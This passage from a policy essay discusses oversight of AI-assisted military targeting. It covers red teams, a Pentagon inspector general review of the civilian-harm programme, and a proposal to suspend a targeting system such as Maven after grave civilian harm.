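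Militaries also rarely record whether software contributed to an error. Military Times reported that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding this information to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties. The change would take little effort, but Chapa cautioned that people may be unable to reconstruct how some AI systems reached a recommendation. The force therefore has to save the inputs and the model version when the system makes the recommendation.

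### Groups assigned to disagree

A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a military plan or target. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm told red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. They were to work independently, sometimes as a formal step in the targeting process. This is a more organised form of the cross-check recommended after the Kabul strike.

For a planned strike, two or three people could receive the target file without the name of whoever proposed it. They would write down the best innocent explanation for the evidence and a fact that would settle whether it is true. If they suggest that a charity uses a suspicious warehouse, for example, someone could check for food deliveries. The target should stay on hold until the planners answer, because otherwise the group could object but not stop the strike.

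People soon learn to discount someone whose job is to object. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups containing a devil's advocate with groups in which one member really disagreed, and found that the groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. A force could therefore rotate the role of objector and let members report that they found nothing wrong. It could also plant errors in the group's files and count both the errors the group finds and the sound targets it disputes, since counting objections alone would reward needless ones.

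### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon set up much of this system after 2022 and then let it decline. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the action plan in a report dated 13 May. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had issued policies, hired staff and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Army had restarted a school for red teams. By the September deadline, the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

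Some of the trouble was bureaucratic. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The committee tracked progress with a tool that relied on offices to report their own progress, and one official told the inspectors that the data were incomplete and inaccurate.

In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but officials acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left or moved to other jobs. The Army ended funding for the red-team instructors and for a shared database of civilian harm due to begin operating on 1 October 2025. The centre needed the database to fulfil three of its nine legal purposes.

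The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The inspectors recommended a plan to ensure that the Pentagon obeyed the law, but the under secretary disagreed that one was needed. They also recommended that the Joint Staff send commands sample material on positive identification, strike cells and cognitive bias, partly because most commands had no recent experience of strikes. The Joint Staff partly agreed, but disputed several findings and said it had checked the commands' progress reports. The inspectors said the Joint Staff supplied no additional evidence for its objections. Both recommendations remained unresolved.

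Two days later, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Army was restructuring the programme and remained committed to reducing civilian harm (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the committee, accused him of breaking the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

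The review is good evidence that the Pentagon stopped maintaining the programme. Much of that finding rests on what officials told the inspectors about their own offices, but the Pentagon's budget estimates for fiscal year 2026 also included cuts to the programme's funding and posts. The review is weaker evidence about whether the plan reduced civilian deaths, because the inspectors examined only whether offices had carried it out.

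The loss of the database may be the hardest to repair. The American commander of the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and The Intercept noted that the database could have helped with that. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The assistant might help a small staff read reports faster, but it can't recover evidence that nobody collected. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that part of the programme may return.

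### Suspending a whole system

Stopping one attack doesn't help with the next if the same software ranked both targets from the same bad data. Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new versions once a service exceeds an agreed level of failure.

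Hudson does not define the trigger. "Grave" could mean ten deaths, or any strike on a school or hospital. "Credible" could mean a preliminary military finding, or photographs and witness accounts that independent investigators have checked. Waiting for proof that the software caused the error would defeat the purpose, because the review is meant to establish the cause. After Minab, an initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, and suspending at that point seems reasonable.

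How broadly "comparable missions" is defined matters even more, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and suspending it everywhere would have disrupted nearly the whole campaign. After Minab, a narrower suspension could have covered only strikes on fixed buildings whose database entries nobody had recently confirmed, leaving missile defence and strikes on moving targets unaffected.

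The proposal also doesn't specify who decides whether to suspend the system. A commander who depends on it and the company that sells it both have a reason to keep it running. An office outside the chain of command could order the suspension, and the defence secretary could overrule it only by giving Congress written reasons. That would preserve civilian control while making someone accountable for the decision.

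Hudson also does not explain how use of Maven would resume. Making resumption depend on the public explanation would have kept Maven suspended for the entire campaign, because the strikes lasted 38 days and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in October. If the suspension instead ended after a fixed period of, say, 30 days, officials could simply wait. Aviation offers a better model. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and the American regulator let it fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the software and the regulator had approved new pilot training. A targeting system could likewise return, one kind of mission at a time, after staff had corrected the fault and reviewers had caught a set of planted errors of the same type.

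The rule faces serious objections. Staff who lose the software still have to choose targets, perhaps from the same stale database and with less help. Feldstein warned the congressional commission against treating AI as the source of every problem, and suspending Maven would not have updated the Minab entry. Even with a good system, a large campaign will produce some terrible errors. If one strike in 1,000 went wrong, 13,500 strikes would include 13 or 14 such errors, so a trigger based on the number of incidents can suspend a system for heavy use as well as for poor accuracy. An enemy could also fabricate evidence or put civilians near targets to try to get the system shut down.

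The worst side effect might be that commanders have one more reason to deny a wrong strike, if admitting it means losing the targeting system. Somebody outside the command must therefore be able to start the suspension using outside evidence.

These objections count heavily against switching off a whole system during a battle, but much less against pausing strikes on old, fixed targets while people check the entries. During that pause, the force should suspend the targets themselves, so that staff can't approve the same list by hand.
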